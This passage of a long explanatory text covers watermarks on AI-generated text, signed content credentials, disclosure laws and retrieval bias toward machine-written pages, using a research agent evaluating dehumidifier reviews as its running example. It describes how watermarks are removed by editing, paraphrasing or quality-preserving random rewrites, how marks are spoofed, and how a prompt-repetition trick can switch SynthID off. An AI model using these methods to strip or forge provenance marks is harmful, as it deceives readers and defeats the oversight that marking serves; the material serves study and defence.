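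The method still needs a real choice between candidates. In a single round with two equally probable words, the two draws differ half the time, and the winner of a mixed pair has a score of 1 three times in four. The average score is therefore 62.5%. If one word has a probability of 99%, almost every pair consists of two copies of it, and the average is only 50.5%. In general, if $C$ is the probability that two draws give the same token, the expected score is

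$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1-C}{4}$$

as Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, explain. The amount of text needed grows with the inverse square of the excess over one half, so a detector would need more than 600 times as many of the predictable tokens to gather the same evidence.

Facts are often predictable in this sense. Anthropic points out that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't affect the choice of word. A model that copies "20 litres a day" from a specification sheet also has to write "20". The watermark on a dehumidifier page will therefore be mostly in the prose around the figures, and it can't show whether the model copied a figure or invented it.

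To check whether watermarking harms quality, Dathathri's team sent a random share of queries in Google's Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model and compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both slightly favoured the watermarked model, but were well within the range expected by chance. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure of accuracy, but there was also no significant difference in correctness when people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side in a separate test.

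The method makes answers to the same question somewhat more alike, so the five chatbot-written dehumidifier lists could be slightly less independent.

### Edits, paraphrases and translations

A token contributes to the pattern only if neither it nor the tokens that determined its scores have changed. Delbianco's team calculates how quickly this weakens the mark when an editor replaces tokens at random. If the editor replaces a share $\delta$ of the tokens, and each score depends on the preceding $h$ tokens, the share of the signal that survives is

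$$(1-\delta)^{h+1}$$

Applied to the 200-token example with $z=6.5$, the formula gives these expected results:

| Tokens replaced | $z$ if one preceding token sets the list | $z$ if four preceding tokens set it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 1.1 |

With a four-token window, replacing one token in ten is enough to bring this passage below the threshold of 4. Watermarks in longer texts can remain detectable after more editing. The detector needs about 2.9 times as much text to make up for 10% replacement, and about 9.3 times as much for 20%. SynthID-Text uses many rounds to collect more evidence from each token, so its signal would be stronger before editing, but edits weaken it in the same way.

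Designers can make a watermark more robust by using the same green list throughout. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, note that this also makes the list easier to reverse-engineer.

Paraphrasing weakens a watermark more than scattered edits do because it changes most of the tokens at once. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduces a new watermark and tests it by having another company's open model reword the marked texts. The detection rate fell to 34.9% for one marked model and 57.0% for the other, while the test flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts. Detecting the watermark after paraphrasing was therefore still good evidence that a text had been marked, but failing to detect it was nearly uninformative. According to the research that Nemecek's team reviews, translation also weakens watermarks substantially, whereas light editing mostly leaves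 them detectable.

Publishers can weaken a mark without meaning to hide anything. A site owner might draft an article with one model and have another improve the style. The second model would then choose many of the words, so the article might carry that model's mark, if it has one, instead of the first model's.

### The argument that a strong watermark is impossible

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, "strong" watermarks are impossible, even if the key remains secret. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without making the text significantly worse. The paper distinguishes these from "weak" watermarks, which only have to resist a specified set of changes.

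One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered text is still as good an answer to the original prompt. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other.

In the proof, an attacker makes such changes repeatedly and rejects any that lower the quality. If a watermark's detector rarely flags unmarked text, marked texts must be a small share of all the good answers. After enough changes, the text will probably no longer be one of the marked ones. The researchers tried a version of this attack on three published watermarks and brought the average score for each below a standard detection threshold, with only a minor loss of quality.

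Zhang's team argues that both assumptions will become easier to satisfy. A model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one, and a much weaker model can propose the small changes. The assumptions are least plausible when a prompt has very few good answers, but those answers are hard to watermark anyway.

The theorem requires the new text to be as good as the old one, but not to mean the same thing. An essay can end up making a different argument if it would still earn the same grade. This would be a problem for a manufacturer that needs its own dehumidifier listed first, unless it counts the ranking as part of the quality, but hardly for a site owner who wants any readable list of dehumidifiers.

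Delbianco's team stresses that some deployed watermarks are still useful despite this result. The five site owners with chatbot-written dehumidifier lists did not try to disguise anything, so a weak watermark would probably catch them. An agent should expect watermarks to identify careless and indifferent publishers more often than deceptive ones.

### Marks on text that the model did not originate

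Attackers can also put a watermark where it does not belong, which researchers call spoofing. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) reviews two forms. In one, the attacker works out which words a key favours and writes new text with the same pattern. In the other, piggyback spoofing, the attacker changes a few words in watermarked text, which can reverse its meaning while the watermark remains detectable.

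Piggyback spoofing is a serious problem for anyone who treats a mark as a company's endorsement. If someone changes "20 litres a day" to "25 litres a day" in a marked article, the detection score will hardly change. Some newer schemes tie the pattern to the meaning of the text, so that the mark survives rewording but not a change in meaning. They might detect an added insult or a reversed recommendation. A changed figure is probably harder to detect, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

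Text that conveys a person's own ideas can carry a real watermark. If the doctor with the rough notes has Claude translate them, Claude chooses every word, and Anthropic confirms that the translation will carry a watermark. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. Anthropic also acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Like a prose detector's flag, the watermark therefore doesn't show who supplied the observations.

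### Which companies mark their text

Google introduced text watermarking in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (Google DeepMind, 2024) and has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since that year. The larger change came in August 2026, when new EU transparency rules took effect. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to apply its marks everywhere instead of only in Europe.

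Anthropic first watermarked text from its new models, then extended the watermark to older ones. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that watermark their text, even when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model samples words, which someone generating pages in bulk through Anthropic's programming interface can do. Text that Claude wrote before Anthropic added the watermark remains unmarked, and much of it is still online.

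Access to the detector is much narrower. Anthropic offers it in a private preview to eligible organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. A commercial research agent checking strangers' pages does not clearly fit any of these groups, though Anthropic plans to widen access. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported on November 20 that most people still had no way to test a text.

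The EU's voluntary code of practice lets companies limit access to text detectors as long as unreliable results could mislead people. An open detector would also let a publisher keep editing a page until the watermark disappeared.

OpenAI built a text watermark and decided in 2024 not to release it. According to Nemecek's team, its objections included easy removal, the number of false accusations that even a low error rate would cause at ChatGPT's scale, and the burden on non-native speakers who rely on AI to write. OpenAI now puts signed metadata or SynthID watermarks in its content and offers a website and an API for detecting them. But its detailed guidance on these marks concerns images, so an agent has no good reason to assume that ChatGPT's prose carries one.

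Mistral, a French developer, does not appear to have documented a text watermark. The EU deadline for systems already on the market passed on December 2, 2026, so some companies may have begun marking text without describing how.

Watermarking is harder for models with downloadable weights. Both schemes described above rely on the software that picks each token, and anyone who runs the model can replace that software. *MarkTune* (2025) instead trains the watermark into the weights, so the model produces marked text with ordinary software. Even if this works well, developers must choose to release marked models, and users must not alter the weights to remove the watermark. It also doesn't add a watermark to the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

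### The dispute over quality, and what outsiders can check

After Anthropic's announcement in August, users complained that the watermark would degrade Claude's output, especially code, and some cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark gained more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic replied that the watermark has no practical effect on quality and that its internal tests had found no change in content, creativity or readability.

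Two of the academics who led the drafting of the EU code also rejected the complaint, arguing that quality suffers only in very short texts (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The code therefore requires watermarks only on texts longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Delbianco's team found in a simulation that text near this length may be too short for a firm verdict once somebody has edited it.

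Nemecek's team tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed, which already changes from one answer to the next. On code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points for one model and by too little to measure for the other. Detection on code was close to random guessing, so the watermark is of little use there. The users' complaint about prose looks wrong for the method in general, but their complaint about code has slight support.

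These tests do not settle how the watermark affects Claude itself, because Anthropic has not released matched outputs with and without it. Anthropic denies that the watermark can identify a user, and the published method embeds no identifying information. But a company could in principle give each customer a different key and check which one matches a text, and no outside experiment could rule this out.

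In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested whether Claude's text is watermarked without having the key. Desyatirikov had Claude end a sentence with one of four words, such as the names of fruits, after different strings of digits. A watermark's choices depend on the preceding tokens, so it should make the preferred word change with the digits.

A published version of this test found no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. Desyatirikov showed on an open model how this could happen. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a sequence of tokens repeats. If the software counts sequences in the user's prompt as earlier occurrences, asking the model to repeat the prompt turns off the watermark in the text being tested.

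A redesigned test found a large shift in Fable 5.1 and little in two models that were then unmarked, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals depended on the digits, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. After Anthropic listed the other two models as marked, Sonnet 5 developed a similar shift on the same prompts without refusing any, but Haiku 4.5 developed no such shift. An unmarked open model also produced a shift as large as Fable's.

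The change in Sonnet 5 is the study's best evidence that the test detected a real watermark. Getting that evidence took thousands of requests to a live model. A reading agent has only a finished page, so it cannot use this test.

### What an agent can conclude from a mark

With the error rates from Kirchenbauer's test, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about $0.984/0.00003$, or 33,000, in favour of the marked model. That is about 100 times the ratio calculated earlier for a flag from the detector Pangram 4. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of watermarks, because Kirchenbauer's team tested unedited text and, as Nemecek's team notes, no company has published the calibration of its deployed detector. But a verified mark on a long passage should convince an agent that the model chose many of the words. The mark should affect the agent's view of whether the claims are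 true only through what the agent already infers from machine wording.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence. Suppose that models wrote 35% of some kind of page, that 30% of those pages came from models with a watermark, and that the mark is still detectable on 70% of them. (All three figures are invented.) Only 21% of machine-written pages would then test positive. The probability that a page without a detectable mark is machine-written is

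$$\frac{0.35\times0.79}{0.35\times0.79+0.65}\approx30\%$$

The negative result lowered the probability only from 35% to 30%. The drop is even smaller if the agent can query one company's detector but not another's, because each company's key finds only that company's marks. The EU code calls for detection systems to work together by February 2, 2027, which may make it easier to check for several companies' marks.

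Delbianco's team proposes that detectors report one of three results: watermark supported, not supported, or inconclusive. An agent should keep those categories in its notes and not rewrite "not supported" or "inconclusive" as "written by a person".

Marks may be more useful for judging independence. If all five chatbot-written dehumidifier lists carry Claude's mark, they probably share a source, which the agent could only suspect before. With the correlation of 0.6 suggested earlier for machine-written pages of unknown origin, the five lists count as about 1.5 independent sources. With the 0.91 that Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for answers from a single model, they count as about 1.1. The change is small because the agent should already have been treating the lists as near-copies.

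## Signed origin records, labels and disclosure rules

If someone changes "20 litres a day" to "25 litres a day" in a watermarked article, the watermark survives, so it can't show that the figure is still the one the author wrote. A content credential, which is a signed record of how a file was made and edited, can show this because it no longer matches the file if even one digit changes. But the record is separate from the text, so people who copy the text often leave the record behind.

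### From statements to a signature

The main standard for content credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project. Suppose the magazine that measured dehumidifiers publishes its test with a credential. In the format that C2PA (2025) describes, the magazine's software would go through four steps:

1. It records statements about the article, which the standard calls assertions. One compulsory assertion lists actions such as "created", "edited" or "published", and a field in it identifies any action that an AI system performed.
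2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the article's exact contents. Any change to the article produces a different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. The hash is the other compulsory assertion.
3. It combines the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It adds a certificate that links the key to its holder. The certificate should come from an authority on C2PA's trust list. The software can also add a trusted time stamp and evidence that nobody has revoked the certificate.

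The record can also list "ingredients", such as an earlier version of the article, a chart from another publisher or the prompt for an AI system. A later reader rarely has the original ingredient, so the software checks the ingredient's own credential when adding it and stores the result.

To verify the credential, an agent recomputes the hash from the article it received and compares it with the stored one. It then checks the signature with the public key, traces the certificate back to the trust list and confirms that the certificate was valid at signing. Without a time stamp, a genuine record stops validating when its certificate expires. Ordinary software can run these checks and pass the result to the language model, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a page looks authentic.

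### What a valid credential proves

If every check succeeds, the agent knows that the holder of a certain key vouched for the record, and that neither the record nor the article has changed since. It still doesn't know whether the article is true. According to C2PA's explainer, the checks establish that the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not that its contents are correct.

The key's holder is usually a product rather than a person. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, certificates go to software and devices that pass a security evaluation, and the core standard deliberately does not attribute content to people or organisations. A valid credential on the magazine's article might therefore prove only that a particular publishing program signed it.

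The credential also doesn't prove that a person wrote the words. If one of the five site owners pastes a chatbot's dehumidifier list into a publishing program, the program can accurately record that it published the text, but it may be unable to determine where the text came from. An agent shouldn't assume that a person wrote the text just because the record doesn't mention AI.

The history can also have gaps. C2PA gives the example of someone who crops a picture in a program that doesn't support credentials and then returns it to one that does. The next signer implicitly vouches for the crop. Similarly, an editor could change "20" to "25" in an ordinary text program and sign the article again, and the new credential would be valid. The hash can reveal a change to the figure only if it was made after the latest signature.

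Extensions to the standard can add a named author or publisher. One, the identity assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group, securely links a person or organisation to their statements about a file. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a Verified News Publishers List. An agent could use tools like these to confirm that the magazine itself vouched for the test.

For an article on the magazine's own website, that confirmation adds little, because the encrypted connection already shows which domain sent the page. It is more useful when another site reprints the test and its credential, because the agent can then confirm that the figures are the magazine's and count the two pages as one source. It helps less with the two blogs that copied only the magazines' ranking, because they wrote new text around it and don't have to list the magazines as ingredients.

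### Why text loses its record

An image file has room for extra data that usually travels with the picture when someone downloads it. Text that someone selects and pastes normally arrives as characters and nothing more. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard offers three ways to attach a credential to text, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements:

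- A web page can carry the credential, or a link to it, in the part of its code that browsers do not display.
- Source code, Markdown and similar files can carry it in a comment.
- Plain text can carry it as a run of invisible characters at the end.

The method for web pages is the natural one for articles, but research agents can easily lose the record because their tools often extract a page's main text and discard the rest of its code. Agents need to verify the credential before extracting the text. Encypher's software hashes everything in the document except the credential, so a publisher's server that writes today's date into the page's code would break the match even if the article stayed the same.

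The invisible method is meant to survive copying and pasting. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between versions of a visible character. C2PA uses one selector for each possible value of a byte. A record often takes up several kilobytes, and a 3-kilobyte one would add about 3,000 invisible characters, more than twice the number of visible characters in a 200-word answer. Copying only part of the text breaks the method, because the excerpt either leaves out the record, which is at the end, or includes it with a hash that no longer matches.

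Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use of the characters breaks Unicode's own rules for variation selectors. They were writing for the committee that maintains Unicode, which had already discussed a different proposal for marking AI text with control characters and generally agreed that such information belongs in a document's markup. C2PA also seems to reserve the invisible method for cases where no other method is feasible, according to the documentation for *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, another implementation.

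The cleaning that protects AI-text detectors from invisible characters would also delete the credential, so an agent should look for a credential and verify it before cleaning the text.

C2PA addresses lost records with a "durable" credential, which combines the hash with a watermark or a fingerprint of the content. An agent can use the watermark or the fingerprint to find a copy of the record stored online. Heavy editing is still a problem for text, because it can remove the watermark and change the fingerprint.

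Few measurements exist of how many articles carry credentials or how many credentials survive republication. Probably very few articles carry them, because C2PA's provisions for text are recent and publishers have to opt in. When adoption is low, a missing credential is almost no evidence that a publisher is careless. Suppose that 2% of careful publishers sign their articles and 0.1% of careless ones do. A valid credential then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of a careful publisher, but a missing one has a ratio of $0.98/0.999$, or about 0.98. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials begins with "Maybe", then advises against assuming anything from their absence alone.

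### Labels that nobody signs

A publisher can disclose AI use much more cheaply by adding a machine-readable label. Abaris (2026), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, proposes putting one in the HTTP headers, the lines of information that a server sends with every page. The proposed header has four values, which fit the pages from earlier examples well:

| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
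| none | AI did not create or substantially change the text | Magazine test |
| ai-modified | A person wrote it and AI helped | Doctor's notes that a model polished |
| ai-originated | AI wrote the first version and a person edited or guided it | Chatbot's product list that its publisher corrected |
| machine-generated | AI wrote it with little or no human involvement | Unreviewed product list |

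The header can also list the model, its provider and whoever reviewed the text, so an accurate header is more informative than a detector's flag.

Abaris acknowledges that anyone can easily fake its header and advises software to treat it as untrusted input. A missing header doesn't indicate whether AI was used. The proposal is an individual's draft that has not been adopted as a standard, and the January 2026 version expired in August.

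One value for a whole page is too coarse when a person wrote the article and a model wrote the sidebar. Weekly (2026) proposes an HTML attribute that labels each part separately. Abaris and Weekly now chair W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, which held its first public meeting in May 2026. W3C, the web's main standards organisation, hosts the group but does not endorse its work. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a separate proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets publishers state how others may use their content, but not who wrote it.

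Web Bot Auth, another IETF project, identifies the agent that requests a page. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a version in which an agent signs its request and includes a web address where its operator publishes the matching public key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. If the agent researching dehumidifiers did this, the magazine could recognise it on every visit, but the agent would learn nothing about who wrote the magazine's article.

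The scheme might help indirectly when agents post text, because a forum could recognise an agent's signed request and label the resulting post as automated. The signature wouldn't cover the post's text unless the agent also signed a hash of it, and readers would learn about the agent only if the forum told them. Even then, a valid signature would not show who operates the agent or whether it is honest.

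### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect, though systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to do so. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it.

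The disclosure duty has a large exception. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody has taken editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an unlabelled article that a model drafted and an editor checked. The doctor's notes would probably qualify too, since the doctor corrected every line and published them personally. The supplier's duty still applies, so the notes could lawfully carry a watermark but no label.

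Because of this exception, an EU label on an article about public affairs is probably better evidence that nobody reviewed it than that AI wrote it. A publisher that reviews its AI-written articles doesn't need to label them, though a cautious one still might. An agent could reasonably give a labelled article the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example of unchecked pages, but it should use the same ratio for any unlabelled article it knows nobody checked.

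The labelling duty probably does not apply to most of the pages in the dehumidifier example, because a shopping list is unlikely to count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. Enforcement also depends on someone finding out that a publisher claimed a review that never happened.

The detailed marking rules are in a voluntary code that six independent experts drafted with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board have since recognised the code as a suitable way to show compliance.

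The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires both signed metadata and a watermark for "containerised" text, which is text in a format that can hold metadata. For free-form text, which can't carry metadata, it accepts a watermark alone. An answer copied from a chatbot into a blog will therefore usually have no signed record, even if the chatbot's supplier follows the code.

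Several smaller provisions could help a reading agent. Signatories must try to preserve existing metadata when their AI systems transform someone's content, and the code encourages those that run search engines to preserve it too. Signatories must also let people download the result of a detection test as a signed file containing a hash of the tested text and the time of the test. An agent that can run the test could store this file with its citation, so a user could later confirm which text it tested.

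The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, 2026, but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). According to CADE, the guidelines exempt routine spelling and grammar corrections. This gives people who write in a second language some protection from having to label ordinary help as AI-generated text.

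China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, cover text more directly. They require AI services to put visible labels on certain generated content, including text, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark content as AI-generated if they find it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if they find neither a label nor a declaration but detect other signs. An agent could usefully keep these three kinds of evidence separate in its notes, because they have very different error rates.

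California's AI Transparency Act, enacted in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio. It doesn't cover text, so an agent can't infer anything about an article from a missing disclosure.

### Why a penalty on labels backfires

Careful publishers are more likely to label their AI-written pages than careless or deceptive ones. An agent that discounts every labelled page may therefore discount the wrong ones. Suppose that careful publishers are right 85% of the time and careless ones 60%, whether or not they use a model. The agent finds 100 machine-written pages and 100 human-written ones:

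| Pages | From careful publishers | From careless publishers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, labelled | 30 | 2 | 83% |
| Machine-written, unlabelled | 30 | 38 | 71% |
| Human-written, unlabelled | 80 | 20 | 80% |

With these invented numbers, machine-written pages are right less often overall than human-written ones (75% against 80%). But the labelled pages are the most accurate group, while unlabelled pages as a whole are right 76% of the time. An agent that penalised pages for having the label would give less weight to its best evidence.

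The result could be the opposite if the law forced careless publishers to label. Where labels are voluntary, a penalty also changes what publishers do. Suppose a page earns a careful publisher €1,000 a year from readers sent by AI search, and labelling it would halve that. Removing the label saves €500 a year. If a regulator has a one in 1,000 chance of catching the omission in a given year, the fine would have to exceed €500,000 for removal to lose money on average. Some publishers would keep the label on principle, but the agent would lose the information from everyone else.

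When Weekly presented the HTML attribute to a W3C mailing list, Fabien Gandon of the French research institute Inria asked what publishers would gain from it beyond complying with EU rules. Weekly replied that the benefits were more obvious for readers, including AI agents. That is probably right, but publishers have to add the label.

An agent can avoid making the problem worse by giving a labelled page at least as much weight as it would if it had detected machine authorship in some other way. It can penalize only contradictions. If a page's header has the value "none" but a long passage carries a verified watermark, somebody has probably made a false statement about the page, even if only by leaving an old setting in place. A watermark without a label is much less suspicious, because EU law allows this for reviewed text.

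Signed identity rewards publishers more directly, because it lets them build a record. If the magazine signs every test and later measurements keep confirming its figures, an agent can give its next test more weight, and the magazine risks its record if it signs a false one. This works equally well for a publisher that uses AI openly, and it even works for one that never reveals its legal name, as long as it keeps the same identity.

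An agent with a damaged reputation can abandon its identity and start another. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing in Web Bot Auth prevents this, and publishers can do the same wherever new identities are easy to create. A reading agent can give a new identity no credit until it has a record, but that also disadvantages honest newcomers. The doctor's first post would have no history behind it, although a hospital with a good record could also sign it.

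A dishonest publisher can also build a good record and then exploit it. A site might publish 200 accurate pages about voltages and tank sizes, which are easy to copy from specification sheets, and then sell first place in its dehumidifier ranking. Its accuracy on specifications would be weak evidence about its rankings, so an agent should judge the two separately.

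## Experiments on whether models favour machine-written text

An agent may treat machine-written pages differently even if it never checks who wrote them. In laboratory tests, several widely used retrieval systems ranked a machine-written version of a text above the human original, and language models cited articles based on their own earlier answers far more often than other pages. Researchers still disagree about the causes, and some systems favour human-written text.

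### Search systems that rank the machine version first

Keyword search, such as the standard method BM25, scores a page by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. A neural retriever uses a trained network to convert the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the pages by how closely their embeddings match the query's. This lets it match "damp basement" with a page that mentions only humidity.

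*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that neural retrievers tend to rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning, and named this source bias. The researchers had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two collections, one of 5,183 scientific abstracts and one of 109,739 Wikipedia passages, then searched the originals and the rewrites together. An unbiased retriever would rank the original first about as often as the rewrite.

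For the scientific queries, the neural retriever ANCE put a relevant rewrite first 24.7% of the time and a relevant original first 15.3% of the time. BM25 put relevant originals first more often, at 26.7% compared with 21.0% for rewrites. Many search systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and each page together and reorders the best results. Adding a re-ranker called monoT5 to BM25 changed the figures to 39.7% for rewrites and 19.7% for originals. It also raised the share of queries with any relevant passage in first place from about 48% to 59%, so removing it to avoid the bias would make the search results worse.

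To check whether the rewrites were better than the originals, the researchers and their colleagues compared 100 pairs without knowing which version was which. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally relevant in 99 pairs and equally well written in 88. The sample was small and the judges were close to the project, but they would probably have noticed a large difference in quality.

The bias was strongest for the top result. Across four neural retrievers and both collections, rewrites scored 7% to 52% higher than originals (relative to the average of the two scores) when only the top result counted, but 2% to 21% higher when the top five counted. An AI search service that reads three pages is therefore more exposed to the bias than a research agent that reads 25.

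### Perplexity or training data

The leading early explanation for why models favour machine-written text was its low perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity and higher relevance scores. For the retrieval model ANCE, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 in each of three collections.

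They also offer a mathematical reason. Most neural retrievers start as models trained to fill in missing words, which developers then train to match queries with passages. Under some simplifying assumptions, any change that makes a passage's words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. A retriever that is better at predicting words should therefore be better at search but also more biased toward machine-written text.

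Their statistical test is less convincing than the temperature experiment. It uses authorship as an "instrument", meaning something that changes perplexity but has no other effect on the relevance score. With only two kinds of author, the estimated effect of perplexity comes down to

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\bar R_{\text{machine}}-\bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{machine}}-\bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

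where $\bar R$ is the average relevance score and $\bar P$ the average perplexity. Machine text has lower perplexity, so $\hat\beta$ is negative whenever the retriever scores machine text higher, whatever the reason. If rewriting also made passages more specific or more direct, the formula would credit perplexity with those effects too. Even so, the estimate was negative and statistically significant in only 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection.

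Wang and colleagues correct each page's score by subtracting this estimate, $\hat\beta$, times the page's perplexity. For the retriever TAS-B on a general collection, the correction cut the relative advantage of machine text from 49% to 10%. On a collection of scientific papers, it turned a simpler retriever's 3% machine-text advantage into a 29% human-text advantage. A fixed correction can therefore create a bias against machine text.

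Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, argue that the bias comes mainly from the last stage of training. Earlier tests had used finished retrievers, most of which developers had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions with passages marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl compared retrievers before and after this stage, using the same scientific and Wikipedia passages as Dai's team. Their results for a retriever called Contriever are the clearest. Positive numbers mean that human originals had the higher score for the top result, and negative numbers mean that rewrites did:

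| Contriever's last stage of training | Scientific abstracts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| None with relevance labels | +20% | +18% |
| MS MARCO | −26% | −23% |
| Human passages from the same collection | −17% | +96% |
| Llama 2's rewrites of those passages | −57% | −50% |

The retriever's design is the same in every row, so it alone cannot explain the bias. The last row also suggests a feedback problem, because new training data from the web will increasingly include machine-written passages.

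Results for the other three retrievers are less consistent. Machine text had the advantage in four of eight combinations of retriever and collection before training on MS MARCO, and in seven afterwards. In the eighth, a very strong advantage for machine text became a slight one for human text. Some of the retrained models had also become much worse at search. One put a relevant abstract first for 46% of the scientific queries before the training and for under 10% after it, so its change in preference may not be typical of retrievers that people use. Contriever, for which Xion and Nejdl used a publicly available trained version, had improved at search.

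They also tested the perplexity explanation directly. For each pair of passages, they checked whether the version that was more predictable to the retriever also had the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, as would happen by chance, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on the scientific abstracts. The measurement required attaching a word-predicting component from another model to each retriever, which may have made it less accurate. Still, if perplexity were the main cause, the figure should have been well above half.

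### How relevance labels could teach the preference

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, offer a possible explanation for both sets of results. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. All five retrievers whose training relied on relevance labels ranked machine text higher on every collection, though some differences were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models, which many builders use for retrieval-augmented generation, gave mixed results. One of them, BCE, strongly favoured human text on most collections.

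The measure is the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, with higher-ranked results counting for more. The label-trained retrievers typically scored about −0.1, which means 55% machine text and 45% human text. The most extreme score was −0.34, or 67% machine text and 33% human text.

Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO had lower perplexity and slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever trained to separate relevant passages from others can therefore learn to give higher scores to text with these features, including machine-written text. Perplexity itself probably contributes little to this effect. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, its correlation with relevance scores was never stronger than −0.033, or about 0.1% of the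 variation in scores.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing the passages that a retriever learned to reject. In one version, it learned to reject only passages that somebody had marked as relevant to a different question, so style was little help in telling good matches from bad ones. The average preference was −0.023, close to neutral, compared with −0.109 when all the rejected passages came from the wider collection. This is good evidence that the choice of training examples affects the bias, but the less biased retriever was also less accurate. The team acknowledges that the rejected passages differed in difficulty as well as style.

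A second remedy needs no retraining. The average difference between the embeddings of machine versions and their human originals points in a similar direction in every collection. The researchers estimated this direction from 1,100 pairs in other collections and removed it from each passage's embedding. This cut the average bias by 33% to 90% across five retrievers. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with text from a newer model, Qwen3-32B.

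These differences were measured between two versions of the same passage. Real web pages differ much more in content, so a small preference for machine wording will often not change which pages an agent receives. The preference matters most when several pages match the query about equally well, as the ten dehumidifier pages do. A builder can measure the bias by having a model rewrite a few hundred known pages and checking which versions rank higher.

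### Keyword search and the agent's own queries

Keyword search's preference for human text depends on who writes the query, so it isn't a reliable way to avoid source bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same six researchers, tested four keyword methods on eight collections, using Llama 3 to rewrite the documents and GPT-4 to rewrite the queries. With human queries, human documents had the advantage in all 32 combinations of method and collection, although one difference was negligible. With GPT-4's queries, machine documents had the advantage in 16 of the 32.

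The reason is vocabulary. Language models tend to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", and a keyword method rewards a page for using the same words as the query. For one of the methods, the team proved that the average score cannot exceed

$$\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_D(w)$$

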